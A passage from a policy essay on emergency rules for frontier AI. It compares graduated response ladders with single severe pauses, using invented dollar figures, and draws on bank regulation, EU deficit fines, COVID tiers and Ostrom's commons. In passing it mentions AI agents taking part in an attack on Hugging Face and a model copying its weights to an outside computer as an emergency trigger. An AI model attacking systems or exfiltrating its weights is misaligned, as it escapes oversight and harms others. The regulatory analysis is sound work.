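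The "cannot rule out" standard places the burden of proof on the developer, so ignorance counts against it and it has a reason to run good tests. If somebody else had to prove that a model was dangerous, the developer would gain from not testing it. The standard also gives the developer a reason to keep testing until it gets a reassuring result, so it should have to publish all of its results.

The phrase is also easier for a company to say. OpenAI's staff could agree on 7 August that they could not rule out a danger, even if some doubted that Astra was dangerous. But a mild admission is less persuasive to others. Anthropic found that its uncertainty about biological risks was enough to justify safeguards on its own models but was a weak argument for industry-wide action. A low standard of proof may protect the public from one developer's model while giving other developers little reason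 to add safeguards.

### What the companies' own accounts can establish

The companies' published accounts are good evidence of what they announced and when. They also show that a developer will sometimes admit to a threshold crossing, or to serious doubt about one, when the law doesn't require it to. Karnofsky's account shows that a senior employee felt strong pressure to reach a particular answer and was willing to say so in public.

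These cases don't show how often this pressure changes a finding. A developer that wrongly decides a model is below a threshold may not know about the mistake, and has no reason to announce it if it does. The two best-documented admissions both came when the response was manageable, but we don't know how many doubtful models the companies quietly cleared. Anthropic and OpenAI are also among the developers that publish the most about their safety decisions, so they may be a poor guide to how a more secretive company would act.

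Outside auditors could help if they saw negative findings as well as positive ones. The Russian-language article *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI set out principles for external audits of its capability tests, its safeguards and its arguments that particular models are safe. The auditors would work within a scope agreed in advance, and OpenAI could limit their access to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI was discussing pilots with several organisations.

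Anthropic's rewrite also offers a way to test Karnofsky's argument. If the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's assessments, the company should be more willing to report high risks now that it has removed that threat. But newer models are more capable and would deserve more warnings under any policy, so counting the warnings in its Risk Reports wouldn't be enough to tell. A better test would have reviewers judge the same old model, with only half of them expecting an adverse finding to force a pause.

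## How graduated responses change the incentive to dispute

Anthropic removed its implied pause, which also removed the pressure to find that no model had crossed a threshold. A regulator could instead keep the pause and add milder responses before it. A *graduated response* is a set of increasingly severe responses, each with its own trigger. If the certifier normally has to take them in order, the set is an *escalation ladder*.

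### Kahn's ladder and the enforcement pyramid

The American strategist Herman Kahn made the escalation ladder famous in *On Escalation* (1965), where he set out 44 rungs between a disagreement and all-out nuclear war. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in the magazine Prospect, counts almost thirty rungs that are ways of using nuclear weapons after the first use. Kahn wanted to show that a war could get worse in stages. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), he meant the ladder to help people understand a crisis, not to serve as a template for one.

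Kahn was describing a conflict in which either side can escalate whenever it likes, and a side losing at one level has a reason to try the next. An emergency rule for AI should instead let a certifier escalate only when the evidence justifies it. But Kahn also thought Americans were too reluctant to use moderate force for limited aims and too ready to use uncontrolled force once committed, as Arms Control Wonk (2009) recounts. A rule whose only response is a long pause creates a similar problem, because the certifier must either do nothing or do a great deal.

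The idea of a ladder as a design for rules owes more to Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*. Their *enforcement pyramid* starts with persuasion at its wide base, where regulators do most of their work. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then fines the company, prosecutes it, suspends its licence and finally revokes it. They argue that a regulator whose only real power is drastic, such as taking a television station off the air, can use it only against the most extraordinary offences. Companies know this, so the threat does little to deter them. They compare this to police officers declining to arrest drunk drivers when the law makes prison mandatory.

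Ayres and Braithwaite also think a pyramid needs a severe top. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, by Braithwaite and a colleague, found a group of agencies that relied on persuasion and almost never used their enormous powers, which included taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that these powers made the persuasion work, but they admit that the data can't show whether these agencies achieved more than the others.

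Their pyramid responds mainly to how a company behaves. The regulator gets tougher when the company refuses to cooperate and eases off when it starts to comply. An AI trigger often concerns what a model can do, and a developer can cooperate fully and still have a dangerous model. Moving up an AI ladder therefore requires evidence about the model. If the certifier treated every objection as a refusal to cooperate, a developer with a good objection would have to keep quiet or face a tougher response.

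### Splitting a $900 million response

Suppose a rule requires a pause that would cost the developer $900 million. A regulator splits it into steps of $30 million, $170 million and $700 million. After a finding at the $30 million step, there is a 30 percent chance that the $170 million step will follow. After that, there is a 20 percent chance of the $700 million step. The developer's stake in the first finding, in millions of dollars, is:

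30 + 0.3 × (170 + 0.2 × 700) = 123

At the $170 million step, the developer would pay that amount and face a one-in-five chance of losing another $700 million, for an expected loss of $310 million. The first finding costs $30 million immediately and brings a 30 percent chance of that $310 million loss, which adds $93 million to the expected cost.

The saving depends on how likely each step is to lead to the next.

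| What happens after the first finding | Developer's stake in that finding ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Both later steps need fresh evidence (chances of 30% and 20%) | 123 |
| The $170 million step needs fresh evidence, but the $700 million step then follows automatically | 291 |
| The $170 million step follows automatically, but the $700 million step needs fresh evidence | 340 |
| Both later steps need fresh evidence, but the developer expects it to appear (80% each time) | 614 |
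| Both later steps follow automatically | 900 |

If each step of a graduated response follows automatically from the last, the developer has as much to lose from the first finding as it would under a single response, and delaying the later steps barely reduces its incentive to dispute that finding. A graduated response reduces early disputes only if each further step requires new evidence and the developer thinks that evidence might not appear.

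A developer that privately knows its model is dangerous will expect the evidence to appear, so its stake may still be close to $900 million. A developer that is confident in its model will expect to lose little more than the $30 million. The ladder therefore reduces the incentive to dispute most for developers that are unsure or have nothing to hide, and least for the ones that a certifier should worry about most. If a developer fights hard over a $30 million step, that might be a reason to look harder at its model, although the developer could have other motives.

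The ladder also gives up a lot of restraint, because only 6 percent of first findings lead to the developer bearing the full $900 million. If cost to the developer is a rough measure of restraint, certifiers would have to confirm the $30 million step more than seven times as often as they would have confirmed the $900 million pause for the ladder to impose more restraint than the single response. That is a large difference to expect. A better argument for the ladder is that it reserves the expensive restraint for models that also look dangerous on later evidence.

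### The dispute that remains

If the evidence eventually indicates that the $700 million step is required, the developer still has $700 million to lose. It has already spent the other $200 million and can't recover it by winning the dispute. The graduated response has therefore postponed the hardest dispute, and prevents it only in cases that never reach that step.

Postponing the $700 million dispute can help because the certifier should know more by then. In the contest model, two sides with $700 million each at stake would together spend $350 million if the evidence is evenly balanced, but only $126 million if it favours one side by 90 to 10. Someone has to collect more evidence in the meantime, however. If the $30 million step only requires the developer to publish a statement, everyone could reach the larger dispute knowing no more than before.

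The safeguards from the earlier steps will also be in place, so a mistaken denial should do less harm, and an impartial certifier should require more proof before ordering a pause. Suppose a pause would have prevented $9 billion of harm if the model was dangerous, but interim safeguards have cut this to $2 billion. By the formula for the standard of proof, the certifier should now order the $700 million pause only if the chance of danger is above 35 percent, instead of about 8 percent. A developer will say that its safeguards have made the pause unnecessary. Sometimes it will be right, and the dispute will then be about how well the safeguards work.

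### Objections to ladders

A ladder has more boundaries than a single rule, and lawyers can dispute each one. In the contest model, two sides with equal stakes together spend half of what each has at stake, so they would spend $450 million disputing the single response. They would spend about $62 million, $155 million and $350 million on the three steps of the ladder. If they fought over all three, the total would be $567 million, which is more than the single response would cost them to dispute.

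Most cases should end sooner. Suppose new evidence leads to a dispute over the $170 million step after 60 percent of first findings, and over the $700 million step after 40 percent of second findings. If the certifier confirms half of all disputed findings, these figures produce the 30 and 20 percent chances in the example, and the two sides spend $129 million on average. That average is somewhat too low, because a developer would also dispute the first finding to avoid paying for later disputes, and its expected spending on those would add close to $70 million to its stake. The two sides still spend much less on average with the ladder, but they spend heavily in cases that reach the last step.

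A developer may also fight the first step because of the precedent. Suppose it plans five more models, and losing now would raise the chance of the same finding against each by 20 percentage points. If each finding would cost it $123 million, avoiding the precedent is worth another $123 million, which doubles its stake. The rule could give a finding at the $30 million step no weight in later cases. Certifiers would then have to argue the same points again for every model, and might treat similar models differently, but that seems acceptable at a step that costs so little.

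A mild first step might also deter nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that an unwilling developer couldn't game. Ayres and Braithwaite would reply that a small sanction deters because harsher ones might follow. A developer that could save $50 million by leaving out a precaution might risk a $30 million response, but it shouldn't risk one with an expected cost of $123 million.

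This reply is correct, but once the event has happened, the developer will fight to avoid the same $123 million that persuaded it to take care. Making the later steps more likely therefore strengthens both the deterrent and the incentive to dispute. The reply also fails if the developer doesn't believe in the later steps. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, says that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations, and an AI developer might doubt that even a rich country would halt one of its most valuable companies. If the developer thinks the $700 million step will never happen, its stake in the first finding falls to $81 million. An undisputed first step could then mean that the developer doesn't expect the later steps to be carried out.

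A developer could also stop just below each threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that improvements made after pre-training, the long first stage of training, can make a model more capable without changing its pre-training perplexity. A developer could therefore stop pre-training just short of the limit and keep improving the model by other means. Pachocki recognises this problem and wants to combine several measures.

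If a line is in the right place, a developer that stops just below it is complying with the rule, not evading it. A ladder also handles stopping below a line better than a single threshold does. A developer just below a single $900 million trigger has to do nothing, while one just below the ladder's $700 million step has already accepted outside tests and a restricted release. Google has used an early line of this sort in its own policy. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's 2025 report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyber attacks. An admission like this should be fairly easy to make, because the company concedes only that the model is getting close.

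The hardest problem for a ladder is speed. If a certifier needs 30 days to gather evidence for each further step, it can't order a pause two steps up until day 60. That schedule might be fine for a model that is slowly getting better at biology, but it is useless against one that is already attacking other companies' computers. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in such an attack, the break-in at Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation, as cited by Exame.

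### Letting the certifier skip steps

The usual answer is to let the certifier go straight to the top in an emergency. Unfortunately, this raises the stake at the bottom. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the certifier will respond to the first finding by ordering the full $900 million pause. The developer's stake becomes:

0.1 × 900 + 0.9 × 123 = 200.7

A one-in-ten chance that the certifier skips steps raises the stake from $123 million to about $201 million. Each extra percentage point adds nearly $8 million. If the certifier is completely free to skip steps, a developer could fear the first finding as much as it would have feared the single response.

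The regulator can avoid some of this by giving the emergency power its own trigger. The certifier could then use that power even if nobody had conceded the $30 million step, so conceding that step would no longer expose the developer to the emergency pause. The trigger should be quick to check, such as a model copying its weights to an outside computer. A finding that it had been met could still cost the developer up to $900 million, so the original dispute would return, but only for events too fast for a ladder to handle.

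A short emergency order would help more. The certifier could stop the model within hours and hear the arguments while it is off. If the $900 million pause lasts 90 days, it costs about $10 million a day, so a three-day halt would cost about $30 million. It might cost more, because interrupting a training run can destroy work and customers who rely on the model would lose it at once. But a developer is much less likely to spend months disputing a three-day halt than a 90-day pause.

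### When one severe response is better

The economist Gary Becker made the classic argument for severe penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated offenders as people who weigh what they could gain against the size of the penalty and the chance of receiving it. A 10 percent chance of losing $900 million should deter a company about as much as a 90 percent chance of losing $100 million, and the first option costs the government less because it has to catch fewer offenders. Andreoni objected that the size of the penalty also affects the chance of conviction, so the case for severe penalties in an AI rule depends on how large that effect is.

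Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of a trigger by 20 percentage points, and certifiers confirm 90 percent of real triggers. The developer should be willing to pay up to $162 million for the precaution under the single response (0.2 × 0.9 × 900), but only about $22 million under the ladder. The single response therefore gives the developer a stronger incentive to take the precaution, unless its severity causes so much dispute or reluctance that certifiers confirm fewer than about 12 percent of real triggers.

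This is a strong argument, and supporters of graduated responses tend to overlook it. A threatened pause can also make a developer start work on safeguards years earlier, but only if the developer believes it can finish them before the dangerous model arrives. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic suggests that staff worked less urgently towards requirements that looked out of reach.

The calculation also assumes that the developer controls whether the event happens. If an ability appears unexpectedly in training, and the precaution would reduce the chance of that by only one percentage point, the precaution is worth only about $8 million to the developer, even under the severe response. The developer will still dispute the finding just as hard, and the public will have gained very little extra care.

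A single severe response is therefore the better choice when the developer controls the event and the evidence is hard to contest. This would apply to starting a training run above a licensed size, releasing a model without a compulsory test, switching off required monitoring or deleting logs. The developer chooses to do these things, and they usually leave records. A model becoming dangerously good at biology meets neither condition very well. The developer chose to train the model but may not have known what it would learn, and experts can disagree about the tests for months.

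Deterrence can fail even when both conditions hold. India controlled whether it tested a nuclear weapon, and nobody could dispute that the explosion had happened, but it tested anyway because it wanted the bomb more than it feared the sanctions.

A severe response may also be right if waiting is too dangerous. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Someone with either view would see a ladder of graduated responses as wasting time collecting evidence that people already have.

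Whether they are right depends mostly on how bad the disaster could be. Suppose that one in ten models that meet the first trigger is dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster while the ladder is still at its lower steps. The ladder saves the developer $777 million on average, compared with an immediate pause. The expected harm from waiting outweighs that saving if the disaster would cost more than about $155 billion. Many people who worry about losing control of AI have a far worse disaster in mind, so for them an immediate pause is clearly better, provided a certifier would order it. If the size of the response makes certifiers unwilling to do so, the developer carries on without even the milder safeguards.

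### Designing a ladder for AI

Here is one way to build the example into a rule. The triggers and responses are invented, like the prices.

| Step | Trigger | Response | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | The developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold | The developer keeps all logs, admits outside testers and runs the model only on monitored computers | It lapses after 30 days unless the testers find something more |
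| $170 million | Outside testers find the dangerous ability, using tests that the developer did not write | The developer restricts release and may not use the model to build its successor for 60 days | The safeguards withstand an agreed set of attacks |
| $700 million | The model or its users get round those safeguards | The developer stops training, under orders that the certifier can renew | The developer passes an agreed monitoring test, and the safeguards from the $170 million step stay in place |

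The cheap steps should be triggered well below the dangerous level, where a false alarm does little damage and there is still time to learn something. They should produce the evidence the certifier will need later, so the $30 million here pays for logs and testers. These steps may cost more than they seem to. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, but Mowshowitz says the companies haven't fully delivered it, partly because protecting their intellectual property makes it expensive.

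Graduated responses also need intermediate steps. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law with incident reports within 15 days, risk reports at least every six months, and a government power to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Losing a model is far more severe than reporting on it, and Amodei's November proposals would partly fill that gap. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, though it could still use the model for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The exemption is sensible because it makes the wait less burdensome without making it less safe. Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed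 limit’ on AI*.

The rule should name in advance the kind of new evidence each step requires. Rerunning the test that justified the $30 million step shouldn't justify the $170 million one, since the developer would then be right to see the second step as nearly automatic. But a developer must not be able to prevent the next step by refusing to run tests, so the rule could let the certifier move up a step if the developer withholds logs or keeps testers out. This would apply Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of getting tougher with companies that don't cooperate. A developer that shares its evidence could avoid the penalty and still dispute what the evidence means.

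Placing the burden of proof on the developer can also undo the benefit of graduated responses. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they cross each successive capability threshold. OpenAI accepts that interpreting such standards will take some judgement. If the developer loses whenever the evidence is inconclusive, the later steps become more likely. Raising the chance of the $700 million step from 20 to 60 percent would raise the developer's stake in the first finding from $123 million to $207 million. Placing the burden on the developer might be worthwhile when the possible harm is very large, but a regulator who does so should expect more resistance to the first finding.

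**Time limits** lower the stakes of each finding. Suppose the $700 million pause consists of up to ten weekly orders that cost $70 million each, and the certifier has an 80 percent chance of renewing each one. The developer's expected loss from the first order, including possible renewals, is about $312 million, less than half the cost of the full pause. But the certifier has to defend up to ten decisions instead of one, and may run out of staff or patience.

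The rule should also say what happens if the certifier does nothing. If the order lapses, an official who wants to avoid an unwelcome finding can wait, as the United States did after Egypt's coup. If the order continues, the developer's stake moves back towards $700 million. The cheap steps can safely lapse. It would be better for the pause to continue until the certifier has ruled on whether the developer may restart, with a deadline for that ruling so that a slow official doesn't keep the developer waiting.

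The conditions for easing restrictions matter as much as the conditions for tightening them. Pachocki's proposed limits would last until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour "achieves a certain concrete milestone", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which look for warning signs in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's condition for ending its own delay is vaguer. The Straits Times reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. That is reasonable for a voluntary delay, but a developer under a compulsory pause would want to know what would satisfy the certifier.

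If nobody can say what would end a pause, the developer has to assume that it could last much longer than planned. Tripling the expected cost of the $700 million step would raise the stake in the first finding to $207 million, the same as changing the burden of proof would. Requiring a milestone that nobody knows how to reach would be worse, since it would make a temporary pause indefinite. People who want an indefinite pause should argue for one openly, because a developer's lawyers will notice if the rule creates one.

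When the pause ends, the developer should return to the $170 million step before resuming normal work. A certifier can then lift the pause without relying entirely on one monitoring test. The developer should also be able to move down to that step without withdrawing its objections to the original finding. If it had to admit that it was wrong before it could restart, it would have another reason to dispute the finding.

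## How existing graduated systems have worked

Governments, villages and AI companies have all used graduated responses, and their records show which parts of these systems tend to fail. American bank regulation has the most complete set of mandatory steps, and hundreds of banks have gone through them.

### Prompt corrective action in American banks

During the bank failures of the 1980s, American regulators often let insolvent banks stay open, hoping they would recover, a practice called *forbearance*. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. It proposed a system of tripwires that would force regulators to act. That December, Congress created one, called *prompt corrective action* (PCA).

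Regulators sort banks into five categories by their *capital*, which is what a bank's owners would have left if the bank sold its assets at their recorded value and repaid its debts. Two of the ratios count risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The leverage ratio treats all assets alike. These were the levels when GAO reviewed the system in 2011:

| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 (highest-quality) capital | Leverage ratio | What follows |
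|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits gathered through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Limits on executives' pay; the regulator can replace managers or force a sale |
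| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | Closure, normally within 90 days |

Congress set the steps but left most of the numbers to the regulators. Under the U.S. Code, a bank is significantly undercapitalised if it is "significantly below the required minimum level" on any relevant measure. The regulators defined that phrase with specific ratios and have since raised the Tier 1 ratios.

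A bank drops to a lower capital category if it falls short on even one ratio. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the example of a fast-growing bank with 9 percent total capital and 6 percent Tier 1 capital but a leverage ratio of 3.5 percent. The bank would be undercapitalised even though it passes the other two tests.

When a bank falls to the lowest capital level, the regulator must put it into receivership or conservatorship, which takes control away from its owners. The regulator can take a different action only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees that it would work better, and must reconsider that decision within 90 days. After about nine months, the exceptions become very narrow. An official who wants to avoid closing a bank therefore can't simply wait, as the Obama administration did over Egypt's coup.

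### Banks that closed on time and still lost money

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and only 30 were open and out of trouble.

Regulators did close failing banks earlier than before. Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015) compare this crisis with the one from 1986 to 1992 in *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?* In the quarter before it closed, the average failed bank had recorded capital of about −1.5 percent of its assets in the earlier crisis and about +1.5 percent in the later one. The three economists conclude that supervisors followed the closure rule faithfully.

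But the FDIC's losses rose from about 14 percent of the failed banks' assets to about 24 percent. All 270 banks that failed after falling into the lower categories cost the insurance fund money, and GAO puts the median loss at 27.7 percent of assets.

This happened because banks recorded their assets at more than they would fetch in a crisis. Balla and colleagues estimate that a failed bank's assets are typically worth 75 to 85 percent of their recorded value during a crisis. Suppose a bank records $100 million of assets and owes $98 million. Its recorded capital is 2 percent, so the regulator closes it. If the assets sell for only $80 million, the proceeds fall $18 million short of what the bank owes. To avoid any loss, the regulator would have had to close the bank when its recorded capital was 20 percent, four times the minimum leverage ratio for a well-capitalised bank.

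The 25 banks that failed without first falling into the lower categories had a median loss of 29.1 percent, almost the same as the other failed banks. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, those that had gone through PCA lost 1 to 3 percentage points less, but the difference could be due to chance. This comparison is a weak test of the whole system because the 25 banks also operated under PCA and may have held more capital because of it. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often keep extra capital to stay clear of the triggers. Balla and colleagues likewise think that PCA and higher capital together reduced the number of failures, though they did not visibly reduce the cost of each one.

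### Steps that came too late

A graduated system should give a certifier time to use its milder steps, but many banks deteriorated too fast for that. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed after two or fewer quarters in the lower categories. For 108 of them, regulators first took prompt corrective action when the bank was already significantly or critically undercapitalised. In 39 cases, the first action was also the last.

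Regulators usually knew about the problems long before that. GAO found that 82.5 percent of 252 failed banks had been on an official watch list, typically for 631 days before they failed. The data also contained warning signs that didn't show up in the capital ratios. In early 2008, bad loans made up 4.5 percent of assets at banks that would later fail, compared with 1.25 percent at healthy ones.

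The law did not force regulators to act on these warnings, and they often acted late. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Regulators improved after that. They reliably closed banks when closure was compulsory, but used their optional, milder powers inconsistently.

GAO recommended that regulators consider extra triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) favours the ratio of a bank's capital and reserves to its bad assets. An earlier trigger would also catch more healthy banks. GAO warns that such false alarms could be expensive for banks that took unnecessary measures to avoid them and for regulators who had to investigate.

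Silicon Valley Bank is a more recent example. It was classed as well capitalised until it failed in March 2023, although it had about $15 billion in unrecorded losses on its bonds, nearly as much as its capital. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The bank failed in about two days, so a graduated system with a 90-day deadline at its lowest level was of no use.

### The dispute over what loans are worth

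Closing a bank wipes out its owners' investment, so they have a strong reason to resist. Regulators told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that prompt corrective action (PCA) helped state officials close banks "often in the face of significant pressure to forbear". An official who has a legal duty to close a bank can tell its owners that there is nothing to negotiate.

But the finding depends on the recorded value of the loans, which leaves much open to dispute. Gallemore (2022), in *Bank financial reporting opacity and regulatory intervention*, studied American banks during the financial crisis and found that regulators were less likely to intervene at those that had delayed recognising expected losses. He found evidence that regulators used the unclear accounts as cover for forbearance, rather than simply being fooled by them. His study measures an association, so other differences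 between the banks could explain part of it.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the certifier affects the measurement. It uses differences in supervisors' strictness that were not caused by the banks' condition. Stricter supervisors made banks recognise more losses, which lowered their recorded capital and made closure more likely and quicker. The FDIC lost less money on the failures as a result, though strict supervision could also reduce lending.

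So even when a threshold is set at exactly 2 percent, there can be a lot of discretion over whether a bank is at 1.9 or 3 percent. An AI rule that forced a pause at a fixed test score would have the same weakness if the developer chose how hard to push the model during testing, because the score might then be a poor measure of what the model could do.

### The EU's deficit fines

The harshest step in the European Union's excessive deficit procedure is milder than the harshest step in PCA, but the EU has had far more trouble using its procedure. A member state's budget deficit should not exceed 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). If it does, the European Commission writes a report, and the Council, made up of national ministers, decides whether the deficit is excessive. The Council then sets a deadline for correcting it. If the country doesn't act, the Council can issue a formal notice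 and finally a fine. Only countries that use the euro can be fined.

Germany and France both exceeded the EU's deficit limit in 2003, and neither seriously disputed its figures. The Commission recommended the next step in the procedure, which was to find that they had not done enough to comply. On 25 November the finance ministers declined to make that finding and put the procedure on hold. Each country could vote on the other's case, though not on its own, and several other governments could expect to need the same leniency later. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain opposed the decision.

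The EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2004 that the ministers had no power to suspend the procedure in that way. But it also held that their failure to adopt the Commission's recommendations was not a decision it could annul. Governments loosened the rules in 2005.

EU governments changed the voting system in 2011, after the debt crisis began. Until then, a fine needed a large majority in favour. Under the new rule, a fine that the Commission recommended would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it within ten days, so a few sympathetic governments could no longer block it.

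The first real test came in 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. The standard fine was 0.2 percent of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. Both countries asked for leniency, and the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing their difficult economic circumstances and their reforms. The Council agreed in August.

The 2011 reform made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but it gave the Commission no new reason to propose one. The Commission had good reasons to hesitate, since Portugal had only recently left an international bailout programme and a fine would have increased its deficit. Ministers still certified that the trigger had been met, perhaps partly because they knew the fine could be cancelled. Their finding, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that the reform had worked.

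The EU has fined governments for misreporting. In 2015 it fined Spain €18.9 million over false deficit figures from the Valencia region, and in 2018 it fined Austria about €26.8 million over debt figures from Salzburg. Spain challenged its fine in court and lost. These fines were roughly a hundredth or less of what Spain had faced in 2016, and they punished a specific past act that investigators could document. The EU could thus enforce honest reporting more easily than it could enforce the response to the reported figures.

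### The smaller fines of 2024

In 2022 the European Commission argued that lower fines would make the sanctions more effective, an official version of the claim that a penalty can be too severe to use. Under the rules that took effect in April 2024, a country can be fined up to 0.05 percent of GDP every six months until it takes effective action.

For France, whose economy produces about €2.9 trillion a year, the first payment would be at most about €1.5 billion, compared with €5.8 billion under the 0.2 percent rule. The reform has reduced what a government could lose from the first decision, but a government that refuses to act for two years could still pay as much as before, because four payments would add up to the old fine.

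By the end of 2025, the EU had never fined a country for an excessive deficit, under the old rules or the new ones. Seven countries, including France and Italy, entered the procedure in July 2024, but a fine comes only after several further steps. In July 2025 the Council found that Romania had not taken effective action, but Romania can't be fined because it doesn't use the euro. It's too early to tell whether ministers will impose the smaller fines the reform introduced. Governments may also care less about the amount than about the humiliation of being the first to pay a fine, which the reform did not reduce.

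### Lombardy's red zone

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people disputed findings within days because the response affected them immediately. In November 2020, Italy began to sort its regions into yellow, orange and red zones, using indicators based on each region's data. In a red zone, most shops closed and people needed a good reason to leave home.

Lombardy, Italy's richest region, became a red zone on 17 January 2021. Its president, Attilio Fontana, challenged the classification in an administrative court in Rome. The dispute was mainly about the reproduction number, an estimate of how many people each infected person goes on to infect. The national health institute had calculated it at about 1.4.

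On 20 January Lombardy sent revised data, which cut the count of people who had fallen ill in the second half of December from about 14,000 to about 5,000. The institute calculates the number from people with symptoms, and its new estimate was 0.88. Lombardy became an orange zone on 24 January. The institute said that it used the same method for every region and that Lombardy had supplied the wrong data, while Lombardy blamed the institute's algorithm.

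Fontana had an obvious stake in a lower number, but the correction seems to have been real. The severity of the response gave Lombardy a reason to look for the error, which is an important point in favour of disputes. Nobody would have searched the records so urgently over a requirement to publish a weekly report. But a region whose errors had put it in too mild a zone would have had much less reason to find them.

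The step was also quick to reverse. A week in the wrong zone hurt shops and families, but far less than a mistake that took months to correct would have. If an AI certifier might rely on faulty data from a developer, it should be able to lift a pause as soon as both sides have checked the correction.

### Greater Manchester and Tier 3

England introduced three tiers of restrictions in October 2020. In Tier 3, the most severe, pubs and bars had to close unless they served proper meals. The government had not published a numerical cut-off for Tier 3, so ministers had to persuade local leaders to accept it or impose it on them.

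Greater Manchester's leaders resisted for about ten days. The mayor, Andy Burnham, doubted that the closures would control the virus, but much of the argument was about money. Workers at closed businesses would receive two-thirds of their wages, and he wanted 80 percent. He also asked for £90 million in support and later lowered this to £65 million. The government offered £60 million. On 20 October the talks collapsed over the £5 million difference, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced that he would impose Tier 3 anyway.

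The restrictions began on 23 October. A national lockdown replaced them 13 days later, so they had little time to show whether they worked.

Unlike Lombardy's dispute over a number, this was mostly an open dispute about who would pay. Burnham could admit that infections were high and still object to the response. But because the government had not published a cut-off, each area had a reason to hold out for a better offer, and a region that accepted Tier 3 early could reasonably worry that one that held out longer would get more.

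### Ostrom and small penalties

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found much more encouraging evidence for mild first steps. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that shared fisheries, forests, pastures or irrigation water, some of them for centuries. One of the eight features she identified that the lasting ones tended to have was *graduated sanctions*, meaning that other users, or officials accountable to them, penalised rule-breakers according to the seriousness and context of the offence.

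In some Japanese villages, guards patrolled the common land and could demand cash or sake from anyone they caught taking too much. A persistent offender might eventually be banished. The first penalty was often smaller than the possible gain from cheating, so it can't have worked by deterrence alone. Ostrom thought it also reassured people. A villager who was caught learned that the guards were paying attention, and could infer that they would catch the neighbours too. Someone who broke a rule in an emergency could pay and go back to cooperating.

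Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of communities that manage shared resources in 2010 and found that the evidence broadly supported Ostrom's principles, including graduated sanctions. But successful communities tended to have several of the features at once, which makes the effect of graduated sanctions hard to isolate. Good monitoring may explain most of their success, with mild penalties making little difference. Communities whose members already trusted each other may also have felt less need for harsh penalties.

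Researchers can separate these effects in experiments, and the results are mixed. The economists Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) had people contribute money to a shared project under no penalty, a mild penalty or a severe one. The severe penalty was large enough to make cheating unprofitable. The mild penalty did not get people to comply when the experimenters imposed it, but it worked much better when the participants had voted for it. People who saw others vote for the rule expected them to follow it.

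A mild penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres in Israel, some of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents treated the fine as the price of a service. The number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

Neither experiment tested the kind of penalty Ostrom described, which grows with each offence. Parents who expected to lose their child's place at the centre after a third late collection might have behaved very differently. The two results still suggest that an AI rule shouldn't rely on a small payment at the first step. A duty to preserve logs and admit testers is harder to treat as the price of breaking the rule, because it makes the next offence easier to detect.

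A mild first response is also less risky in the villages Ostrom studied than it is with AI, because one farmer who takes too much water does limited damage and neighbours can see it happening.

### OpenAI's alerts

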